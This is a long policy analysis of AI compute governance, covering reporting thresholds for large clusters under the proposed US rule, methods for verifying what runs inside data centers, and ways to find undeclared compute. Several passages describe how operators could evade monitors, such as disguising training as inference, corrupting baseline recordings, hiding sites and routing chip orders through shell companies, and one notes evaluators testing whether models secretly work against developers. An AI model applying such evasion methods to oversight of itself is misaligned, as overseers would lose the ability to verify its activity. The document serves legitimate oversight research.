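A speed threshold is ambiguous unless it specifies a number format. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers but only about 50,500 with 8-bit numbers. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out the omission when the order came out and listed possible formats of up to 64 bits. At 64 bits, an H100 reaches only about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second, so the threshold would be 1.5 million chips. The words "for training AI" make 64 bits hard to defend, since developers train in formats with fewer bits, but they don't settle whether to use 16 or 8.

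The proposed rule removed two other ambiguities, either of which could have changed a company's total by a factor of two. It excluded sparsity, the shortcut that doubles the speed listed on Nvidia's data sheets, and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It still did not specify the number format.

Newer chips greatly reduce the hardware needed to reach the threshold. About 20,000 of Nvidia's B300s reach 10²⁰ FLOP per second at 8-bit precision. They fit in 280 racks and need about 44 megawatts of IT power, judging by Epoch AI's figures for a Meta site in Aiken, South Carolina. At 35 percent utilization, a cluster at the threshold could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 33 days.

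The next table shows how many campuses are above each threshold. It uses Epoch AI's site estimates and leaves out Alibaba's Zhangbei campus, whose estimate Epoch AI later cut from 130,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) to about 32,000.

| Date | Above 50,500 H100e (8-bit reading) | Above 101,000 H100e (16-bit reading) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 3 | 0 |
| End of May 2026 | 31 | 21 |
| Early November 2026 | at least 35 | at least 23 |

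The three campuses in September 2024 were Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100e, and Google's sites in Papillion, Nebraska (80,000), and New Albany, Ohio (54,000). Colossus 1, then the largest known AI site, was about 1 percent below the threshold when measured at 16-bit precision, so xAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

The November figures add four campuses from Epoch AI's changelog to the May list. Meta's sites in Aiken and in Los Lunas, New Mexico, are above both lines. Huawei's sites at Horinger and Wuhu are above only the lower one, and an American rule would not cover them. The figures are minimums, provided that no later revision moved a May site below a line. Epoch AI tracked 99 sites by November, so the full count is probably higher.

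These figures count campuses, and may be too high because a campus can contain several clusters that are each below the threshold. But Epoch AI's database is also missing many sites, especially from 2024. The September 2024 count could therefore be wrong in either direction, but such errors are far too small to explain the growth since then.

Far fewer companies than campuses would have to report. In May 2026, eight known companies owned 20 of the 21 campuses above the higher line. Google had six, Microsoft four, Amazon three, Meta and SpaceXAI two each, and CoreWeave, Fluidstack and Oracle one each. The data did not include the owner of the chips at the last campus, in Malaysia. BIS estimated in 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or clusters, a range that would still have covered the eight known owners two years later.

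### Speed, power or chips

Total speed is the most relevant measure if the government wants to know who could train a powerful model. But companies can disagree about how to calculate it, so the rule should name the number format, exclude sparsity and keep the proposal's way of counting operations. The rule could also include a table with an official speed for each common chip, so that companies only have to multiply by the number of chips they have.

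A chip count is simpler to report and to compare with sales or customs records, but chips differ too much in speed for a single count to work as the threshold. A cluster needs about 20,000 B300s to pass the 8-bit threshold, or about 340,000 of the much slower H20s.

Power is the easiest measure to check from outside, because utilities meter it and analysts can estimate it by counting cooling units. But 50,500 H100e needs about 43 megawatts at Colossus 2, 64 at New Carlisle and 105 at Horinger. A power threshold low enough to cover clusters with the most efficient chips would also cover many ordinary data centers with few or no AI chips.

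The rule works better if it uses both speed and power. Speed could determine whether the full reporting duty applies, while any site with AI chips and more than 40 megawatts of IT power would have to report its speed, even if it was below the threshold. Owners would then have to put their calculation in writing, and the agency could check it.

### Owner, operator or user

The drafts did not make clear which companies at a shared campus had to report. At Abilene, Oracle clearly possesses the cluster because it owns the chips, and Crusoe, the builder, could count as developing it. OpenAI rents the capacity, and lawyers could disagree about whether a customer with exclusive use of a cluster "possesses" it. The government may count the same chips three times if all three companies report, or receive no report if each assumes another will file one.

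A rule based only on ownership would also have missed Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1, because SpaceXAI kept ownership of the chips.

A clearer rule would require the owner to report the chip inventory, the operator to report the power and network layout, and the developer to report the training use. All three would use the same site number so that the agency could combine their reports without double counting. The rule could also require the owner to name the operator and developer, so that the agency could tell if a report was missing.

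A reporting rule needs to treat foreign customers and foreign sites separately. Biden's order told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that trained a model above 10²⁶ operations on a large cluster. The September 2024 proposal applied to people in the United States and to companies organized under American law, including their foreign branches, so it could cover Oracle's site in Batam, Indonesia. It might not cover a cluster owned by a separate company incorporated abroad, even one controlled by an American parent, and it would not cover G42's chips at Stargate UAE.

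### Where one cluster ends

The order's "single datacenter" condition left a large gap, because the term can mean one building or a whole campus. Suppose an owner has four neighboring buildings with 40,000 H100e each. If each building counts as a separate data center, none reaches even the lower threshold, although the owner could use all 160,000 H100e for one training run.

BIS closed this gap by dropping the condition, so that only the network defined a cluster, but this risked making the definition too broad. The connection could be "transitive", meaning that if building A is linked to B and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster. Cloud companies link their sites with fiber that carries far more than 300 gigabits per second in total, so on a broad reading, every connected site in a region, or even in the country, would be one cluster. The proposal limited the test to "data center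 networking" but did not define the phrase.

It also did not specify what has to exceed 300 gigabits per second. Servers with H100s commonly have several 400-gigabit network ports, so they exceed the threshold on any reading. A server with two 200-gigabit ports exceeds it only if the threshold applies to the whole machine rather than to each port. A company could avoid reporting by choosing slower ports, though this would slow training somewhat.

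The simplest solution is a threshold that doesn't depend on how the chips are networked. An owner would add up all its AI chips within 10 kilometers, the distance Epoch AI uses as a rule of thumb for a single site, and report if the total exceeded the threshold. The report would include how the buildings are connected and whether the company also uses links to other campuses for training. Owners would sometimes have to report a campus that holds several separate clusters and can't run one large job, but this would only involve filling out a form.

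### How often, and when the threshold should move

Under the proposal, companies would report on the 15th of January, April, July and October, and each report would cover plans for the next six months. Including plans matters because large clusters can be built quickly. Colossus 1 was built within about five months, so a quarterly report could have included the plan when work began, but an annual report might have come months after the cluster started up.

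Under quarterly reporting, if a company rents an existing cluster the day after a deadline, the government may not hear about it for three months, and answers to its questions can take another month. The record capacity for a single site grows by about 35 percent in an average quarter. A quarterly form would be enough if companies also had to send a short notice within, say, two weeks of a change of main user or a 25 percent increase in capacity.

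The proposal was also unclear about whether companies had to keep reporting finished clusters. BIS explained that a company would keep reporting as long as it met the requirements, but the regulation applied to acquiring, developing or "coming into possession" of a cluster, not to having one. A company that built a cluster and then changed nothing could stop reporting after confirming for seven quarters that it had no new activity. A duty that covers possession, as the order's did, would avoid this.

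The order required Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly, and BIS expected that updates might keep the number of reporting companies down. Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. If it had grown 3.3-fold a year, as the largest site did, it would have risen from 10²⁰ in September 2024 to about 1.4 × 10²¹ by the end of November 2026. At 8-bit precision, that equals roughly 720,000 H100e, which all five of the largest campuses exceeded, but only Colossus 2 exceeded the threshold at 16-bit precision.

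A rising threshold suits a government that wants to follow the leading developers. It is a poor choice for a government worried about a particular capability, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is no less dangerous when larger runs exist. Better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold over time. A government could serve both purposes with two thresholds, a fixed one that triggers a one-page inventory and a higher one, raised each year, that triggers detailed questions.

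### Keeping the reports secret

Most large campuses are easy to find, but their chip inventories, customers and training plans are not public. A complete federal list would be valuable to a competitor, and even more so to anyone choosing a site to attack.

The Defense Production Act gives the reported information strong legal protection, but it can't stop hackers from stealing it. Section 705(d) prohibits the government from publishing confidential information that it collects this way unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. BIS acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive and asked for comments on how to collect and store it, but proposed that companies send their first notices by ordinary email.

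An agency could reduce the damage from a leak by storing site inventories separately from details of training runs and security, and by giving each official access to only one of the two sets. It could still publish national totals, but it would have to be careful with regional figures, because the total for a state with only one large owner would reveal that company's capacity.

### Objections and replies

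BIS estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying with the rule. That is about two and a half full-time jobs, or 333 hours per company if 15 had to report. This labor would cost very little compared with a campus. The estimate may be too low, since BIS could ask further questions about almost any risk to national security, and lawyers would review every answer. But this concern applies mainly to the questions about models, because an owner already knows how many chips it has at each site and how much power they use.

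In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds. Compute is an imperfect guide to danger. A small model trained on biological data may be riskier than a much larger chatbot, which is why Biden's order had a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models. The criticism is weaker for clusters, because a report on a cluster shows the government where large-scale training is possible and doesn't imply that anything dangerous is happening there.

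The most serious objection is that the government lacks legal authority for the rule. The Defense Production Act defines national defense mainly as military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and related activities. Opponents can argue that Congress never meant the Act to support permanent supervision of commercial software. BIS replied that weapons makers, intelligence suppliers and cybersecurity companies would depend on these models, so the government had to know who could produce them and whether the models were reliable and secure.

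BIS's argument is strongest for clusters, because a list of who owns computing capacity resembles an ordinary industrial survey, which typically covers production, supply chains and investment. Test results for commercial chatbots are harder to fit into that category. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a broad rule would have been harder to defend in court than a year earlier. The act's reporting power also expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

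Even a modest survey can fail on procedural grounds. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, used emergency approval to require cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. A mining company and an industry group sued in Texas, and a judge temporarily blocked the survey. The EIA then agreed to destroy the data it had collected and start again with public comment.

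A law that explicitly required reporting would avoid the dispute over authority. In April 2024 four senators led by Mitt Romney proposed requiring companies that sell or rent large amounts of AI hardware to report large purchases and uses to a federal body. A related bill followed in December and expired with that Congress a few weeks later.

### What governments learn without such a rule

American officials still receive a lot of information about campuses, but it is scattered among agencies that collect it for other reasons. Air regulators have lists of generators and turbines, utilities have power requests and meter readings, and Texas is collecting ownership and power data for its audit. The EIA has begun to survey data centers about their energy use. None of these organizations needs to know which chips are in a building. NERC came closest in a May 2026 alert that asked planners to find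 out what each site is for, but the alert is not binding.

California, New York and Illinois have laws that apply to AI developers rather than to sites. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. California's law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of them must report serious incidents, and the larger ones must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law does not require developers to tell the state where they train their models, and a cloud company that only rents out chips does not count as a developer.

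Separate European Union laws impose reporting duties on model developers and data centers. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. It must also keep technical documentation on the compute, time and energy used for training, and provide it on request. EU energy-efficiency rules require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power, about one-hundredth of the power of a cluster at the American threshold, to report their capacity and energy use every year. These reports do not identify the models that a site trains, so an official would have to combine the two sets of records to link a model to a building.

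On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the government cannot enforce it in court. An auditor could ask for a list of clusters, but the companies have not promised to give one to the government.

Securities law requires some of the most useful disclosures, such as those in SpaceX's share-sale filing. A private company that isn't selling shares to the public doesn't have to make them.

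## Checking what is done inside a known campus

Even if every owner reported its clusters truthfully, a government would know only where the chips were and how fast they could run. It would still have to find out what they were computing. Power meters, network equipment, chip records and people inside the company can each provide some of that information.

### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the fullest case that a few known sites make oversight workable. It argues that compute is easier to govern than the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and made by a concentrated supply chain. Conditions in 2026 support some of these claims better than others.

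The largest sites have become easier to detect. The paper described AI supercomputers that used up to dozens of megawatts, while Colossus 2 now has 1,246. But a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 31 megawatts for 90 days, and a site using that much power is easy to overlook. The paper also notes that finding a data center does not reveal which models are on it.

Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, a property called *excludability* that published algorithms lack. Excludability is most useful to a government when one company owns the chips and another uses them to develop a model. Amazon could cut off Anthropic at New Carlisle, but SpaceXAI owns the chips it trains on, so a government would have to compel SpaceXAI itself. The developer also has to be cut off before training ends, because it can copy the finished model to another site within minutes.

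An inspector with access to a campus can quantify its computing capacity by counting the chips and looking up their speed, but this doesn't measure how much compute went into a particular model.

*Supply chain concentration* has weakened somewhat. When the paper appeared, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, made most of the advanced AI chips, so governments could in principle track chips from the factory. Huawei's Horinger campus now runs on about 112,000 of Huawei's own Ascend chips, which a registry of American sales would not include. Chipmakers had also sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and a new registry would have to locate these chips after their sale.

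### What a check has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. For declared work, a verifier has to confirm that the models came from the training the developer described, and that they have the required properties, such as passing a safety test. For undeclared work, it has to account for all the computing at known sites and make sure that there are no hidden sites. The first three tasks concern known campuses, and a verifier can begin them from outside the campus.

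### Power and construction

Satellite images and a utility's hourly readings show a campus's capacity and how much of it is in use. A faster meter could also detect the power swings of a large training run, which occur about once a second as the chips pause together to exchange results. Inference for thousands of customers doesn't produce such regular swings.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated how well a meter could detect the rhythm of AI training in a datacentre's power draw. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, and a detector tuned to one frequency loses it, so they used a method from sonar that tracks a drifting signal. With at least two readings a second, the method detected 96 percent or more of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of inference recordings.

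They also tried eight ways to disguise training. The most effective one escaped detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detector caught at least 87 percent of the runs that used it, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. If that rate applied to each day at each site, a verifier watching 99 sites would get about one false alarm every ten days. In small experiments, training with this disguise needed about 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same result.

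Real campuses may be harder to monitor this way than the simulated one, where a single job accounted for 90 percent of the computers' peak power. Colossus 2 has three users, so perhaps no single job there uses that large a share. Batteries that smooth the load for the grid would also blur the signal, so the meter might have to go between the batteries and the chips. The method detects a rhythm in power use, so it can mistake other jobs with a similar cycle for training.

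Measuring how much computing took place is harder. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers calculate the largest amount of hidden work that a power record cannot rule out. They express it as a fraction, β, of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. The limit set by energy is:

β = h × (r₁ − r₀) ÷ r₂ + overhead

Here h is the declared work as a fraction of capacity. An operation of declared work uses between r₀ and r₁ units of energy, depending on the number format, the voltage and where the data is stored, and a hidden operation uses at least r₂. The overhead term covers uncertainty about fans and idle chips. For example, if declared work takes half the capacity and uses 1 to 1.4 units of energy per operation, and hidden operations use 1 unit each, then β is 0.2 plus the overhead term. Hidden work also has to fit into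 the time that declared work leaves free, so the smaller of the two limits applies.

Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave a β of 1.16 in the worst case. β can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. It fell to 0.059 when the verifier had much more information, including a chance to re-run the declared work under known conditions. Even at that value, a giant campus could hide a lot of work. Colossus 2 could perform 1.1 × 10²⁸ operations in 90 days at its 16-bit peak, and 5.9 percent of that is 6.7 × 10²⁶, more than Grok 4's training took. A power meter may therefore reveal that a campus is training something, but not that it stayed below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

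### Sensors beside the chips

A sensor on a chip's own power cable gives a much clearer signal. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on AI models that were new to it. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power draw dips briefly when it updates the model's parameters.

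The software caught three of the four tested methods of disguising training as inference at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, and adding a test for the dip raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

That approach requires examples of forbidden work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, so the verifier did not have to guess how an operator might cheat. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically after three seconds. However, if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording the permitted work, the monitor can later miss training without any sign of a fault. Running a known training job as a test exposes only some of these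 failures.

Both experiments used a single H200 hosted by Amodo Design, a company that provides equipment for this kind of research, and Kimpson's model was tiny by frontier standards. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a campus system would have to combine readings from many chips or monitor only a sample.

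### Network links at the boundary

A campus sends and receives all its data over a limited number of fiber links. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that taps every link and computes a *hash* of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work could have produced it.

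If the operator has misreported a fraction q of its records, the chance that k random checks expose at least one false record is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With 0.1 percent misreported, 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance. The number of checks needed does not depend on the amount of traffic, so this step gets no harder as a campus grows. A passive splitter gives the operator and the verifier copies of the same light signal, so the operator can see everything the verifier receives.

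The taps make it hard to get the results of an undeclared training run out of the campus, but they do not prevent the run itself, so they help less if the developer uses the secret model only inside the campus. Inspectors would also have to make sure that there were no untapped links or hidden transmitters. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team, but they have published only a design. It builds on a similar idea, a "digital perimeter" around a cluster, which Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) describe in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

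### Inventories, logs and partial re-running

None of these measurements shows what data a developer used or what the resulting model can do. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to find out from traces that training leaves on the chips. The title refers to a language model from DeepMind. His scheme has six steps:

1. Governments track AI chips from the factory, so that the verifier knows who owns each one.
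2. At random moments, software built into the chip pauses its work and copies the part of the model held in its memory. The operator stores the copy, and the chip or a trusted server keeps a hash of it.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
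5. For each hash, the developer provides the transcript of the run that produced it. The two sides then re-run parts of the training to confirm that the transcript is genuine.
6. The verifier checks the transcript against the rules, such as a compute limit or a ban on certain training data.

A set of parameters is almost impossible to produce except by the training that created it, and the scheme relies on this. A developer could still fake a transcript, but Shavit thinks verifiers could develop tests to expose one.

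Inspectors need to check only a small sample of chips. For each monitoring period of m days, the number is:

s = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q × (1 − e^(−f × m))) × m ÷ T

Here p is the desired chance of catching a forbidden run, q is the share of the chips the run uses, f is the number of copies each chip makes per day, and T is the length of the run in days. One example is a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP at Colossus 2, with the campus treated as 1,475,000 H100s. Shavit cautiously assumes that chips run at full speed, so the run needs only 0.87 percent of them. If each chip makes one copy every ten days, inspectors would have a 90 percent chance of catching the run by checking about 92 chips every 30 days, or 1,120 a year. One or two people could do that, since Shavit expects an inspector to handle at least 1,000 chips a year. The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, because copies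 made before a run passes the limit don't prove a violation.

Re-running the training is more demanding. Repeating 1 percent of a run the size of Grok 4's would take 10,000 H100s about 17 days at 35 percent utilization. The results may not match exactly, because small differences in hardware timing can change the arithmetic. A developer could in theory prove cryptographically that it did the training as declared, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven problems that must be solved before such proofs are practical.

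The largest gap is that the logging software does not yet exist. Shavit acknowledged that many chips already in use lacked the necessary security features and that it might not be possible to add them. Until the software exists, an inspector can count chips and read the operator's job records, but a determined operator could falsify those records.

### Inspectors, interviews and embedded evaluators

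People can find out why a job is running, which no sensor measures. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews the methods closest to ready, because neither requires new technology. The reliability of these methods depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. Resident inspectors could also protect the sensors, look for unlisted equipment and supervise the recordings that Kimpson's method depends on. For exported chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests remote video inspections of data centers, which are intrusive only during setup.

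Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent methods: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. If three methods each had a 60 percent chance of detecting a violation and failed independently, at least one would detect it 94 percent of the time. Methods that depend on staff, such as whistleblowing and interviews, might fail together if a government threatened employees, so it makes sense to combine them with technical ones.

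Developers have begun to admit outsiders voluntarily. Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised on 12 September 2026 to do the same. By mid-October, six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had office space, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Another evaluator, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has less access and needs approval to publish.

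OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. OpenAI will give it selected models, training data and monitoring records. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of Altman's promise.

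Independence is a further concern, because the companies choose their reviewers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic also pays one of them, the consultancy Accenture, with which it already has a joint business. An open letter from a group of evaluators objects to such commercial ties. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also considers the number of reviewers too small, saying in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab."

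The evaluators examine models, incidents and safety practices rather than buildings and chips. If the ban on architecture covers parameter counts, METR cannot calculate a model's training compute from its size and would need hardware records. A government could ask the evaluators to compare a developer's training records with the chip counts and power data for a campus, which would come closer to verification than either source alone.

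| Method | What it can show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | Capacity and construction progress | In use |
| Chip inventory | Exact capacity, missing chips | Possible now, with access |
| Fast power meter for a site | Whether a large training run is under way | Tested in simulation |
| Current sensor on a chip | Type of work | Tested on single chips |
| Network taps | Whether outgoing data matches declared work | Design only |
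| Snapshots and partial re-running | How a developer trained a model | Needs new chip software and trusted clusters |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Purpose of a job, hidden violations | Possible now, reliability unclear |
| Embedded evaluators | Safety practices, incidents, model behavior | Started at Anthropic and OpenAI |

### The limits of checking compute

Better training methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability needs, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller runs. In Shavit's scheme, halving the size of the smallest run that inspectors must detect roughly doubles the number of chips they must inspect. He replies that the most worrying models will probably be those at the frontier, which remain large. That is reasonable if the aim is to slow or observe the leaders, but oversight of compute can only delay access to a capability that stays dangerous once training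 it takes little compute. Governments could also restrict research on more efficient methods, although checking compliance would be harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses that problem.

Reinforcement learning is hard to distinguish from inference because most of its computing goes into generating attempts at a task. A sensor can detect the occasional parameter update, but the rest may look like serving customers. A rule that limits training is therefore harder to check than one that requires developers to account for all the computing at a site. A full account also covers running finished models, which matters if the concern is how widely a developer uses a model.

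On a shared campus, a cloud company may not know what its customers are computing, and Sastry and colleagues warn that making it monitor them would threaten their privacy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also proposes auditing how much capacity each customer received, which is less intrusive. These audits would show the verifier which customers to question, but not what those customers did with the capacity. Separate power meters for each customer's halls would help in the same way.

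Developers also fear that inspectors will steal their methods. Hashes, secure facilities for re-running and neutral sites for chip inspection limit what a verifier learns. Sensors are riskier. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used similar physical measurements to reconstruct model designs, parameters and even users' text. But their own detector lost little accuracy when they cut the recording rate by a factor of 256, to about 39,000 readings a second. An agreement could cap the rate at whatever the check needs, although someone would have to test how much a slower recording still reveals.

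A government could misuse this access to favor certain companies, punish critics or watch what private customers do. Baker and colleagues recommend applying the checks only to operations that use thousands of chips for months, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The approval requirement matters most for chip features that can both report a violation and shut the hardware down. Neither safeguard removes the risk if one government controls all the parties. So far, these safeguards are described in more detail in research than in any law.

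### Agreements between countries

Rival governments would need stronger checks than a domestic regulator does, because neither can raid the other's offices or prosecute its executives. Harack and colleagues analyze several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and politics. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make such agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) assumes strong political support and uses limits on training compute as a stand-in for safety, because the science of judging a model's safety directly is still immature.

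Nuclear inspection is the usual precedent. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could catch training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. His estimate assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. With the roughly 38 million H100e estimated for November 2026, the same method gives about 290 inspectors, or 29 if the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. A workforce of that size is affordable, but it could catch these runs only if every chip were registered and had the logging software, and if both governments let the inspectors in.

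*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps, while AI is advancing much faster. Governments would also have to settle questions that can't be answered with sensor data. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) asks what powers an international agency should have, how countries would share control of it, and what should happen when it finds a violation. Trying the methods first on exported chips, where the United States already has rules to enforce, would let both sides find weaknesses before a treaty depended on the methods.

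## Looking for large compute that nobody has declared

Inspectors can check only the sites they know about. An analyst can estimate how much computing capacity might escape them by treating the problem as accounting:

Unlocated capacity = chips delivered − chips retired − chips at known sites

An estimated 37 to 38 million H100 equivalents (H100e) were operating worldwide in late November 2026. Epoch AI had located about 46 percent of them, which leaves about 20 million H100e at sites missing from its database, nearly 14 times the capacity of Colossus 2. The remainder ranges from 8 million to 26 million across Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for its coverage.

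### Why most of the remainder is ordinary

Google alone accounts for a large part of the gap. At the end of 2025, the Google sites that Epoch AI tracks held less than a quarter of the company's working capacity, which left about 3 million H100e unlocated. Google was not hiding this capacity, much of which is presumably in older or smaller buildings, while Epoch AI looks mainly for large, recent sites.

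Analysts can identify the owners of far more chips than they can locate. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from Epoch AI's estimate that chipmakers had delivered 20.2 million H100e, of which 15.7 million belonged to named companies. Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI counts as a group, had 1.12 million, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million H100e unaccounted for, but this figure is a judgment because nobody has done the tracing.

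The sales estimates are too rough to confirm it. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model, which calculates shipments from revenue and prices, gives 2.54 million. At about 2.5 H100e each, the difference is over a million H100e, as much as the whole unexplained remainder. The model also overestimates the number of Nvidia's older Hopper chips by about 300,000, but this offsets only a quarter of that difference. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates.

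Governments could get better counts of AI chips from the factories that make them. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging for these chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would have to search for hidden capacity only once, when an agreement began. But a manufacturer can be wrong about who its customers are. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million pieces of silicon for Huawei's Ascend 910B chips on orders from shell companies, after US export controls had taken effect.

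### Finding the building

A large site needs conspicuous equipment to get rid of its heat. The Google building in Omaha described earlier has seven big cooling towers for about 210 megawatts. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would need about 33 towers, while a 30-megawatt site would need one.

Koopmanschap and Barten use American building statistics to work out when cooling equipment stops being a useful clue. Cooling towers are found at 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters, but only 3 percent of smaller ones. A 10-megawatt AI site can fit into 2,000 square meters, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks odd. A one-megawatt site would more likely use chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

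The best evidence that 10 megawatts is about the limit comes from Joshua Clymer's program for detecting data centers in satellite images. In its test sample, the program detected every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, which were between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit depends on this single analysis. Some large buildings may also be harder to spot. For example, Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

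Analysts can recognize a data center without knowing what its computers do. One estimate puts the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and it probably leaves many out. An AI site of a few tens of megawatts can therefore look like any other data center, even in plain view. Gigawatt sites are rare enough that analysts can investigate each one.

Thermal images can show that a plain building gives off far more heat than a warehouse would. An owner can put the equipment underground, but the heat still has to come out somewhere.

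Electricity records can also help reveal undeclared compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Unlike an office building, they draw power day and night, but so do aluminum smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with an average capacity of 75 megawatts, so a steady load of that size is weak evidence of AI. A site with its own power plant may not appear in a utility's records. *Mechanisms* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a state might be able to power a secret site without the grid.

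Workers and suppliers can also reveal an undeclared site. When two bomb threats emptied a Utah construction site in 2026, thousands of workers were there, and keeping that many people quiet would be difficult. Baker and colleagues suggest asking suppliers of specialized data center components for their records and checking declared sites for hidden rooms. They also suggest questioning implausible claims, such as an AI company saying it uses a billion dollars' worth of computing for weather simulations. Spies and whistleblowers can reveal the purpose of a building that looks ordinary from above. All these sources are less useful for smaller sites, which need fewer workers and deliveries.

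### How large a secret site could be, and for how long

Koopmanschap and Barten expect most sites above 10,000 H100e to be detectable if nobody tries to hide them. They can't rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think the upper end would be difficult. Their upper limit for a single hidden site is about a million H100e, which assumes that all the compute they expect to stay untraced is in one place. At Colossus 2's efficiency, that site would need about 845 megawatts, more than Abilene has, so a secret campus of that size is hard to believe. They also say that concealment needs more research and that intelligence agencies may be able to find sites that public researchers can't.

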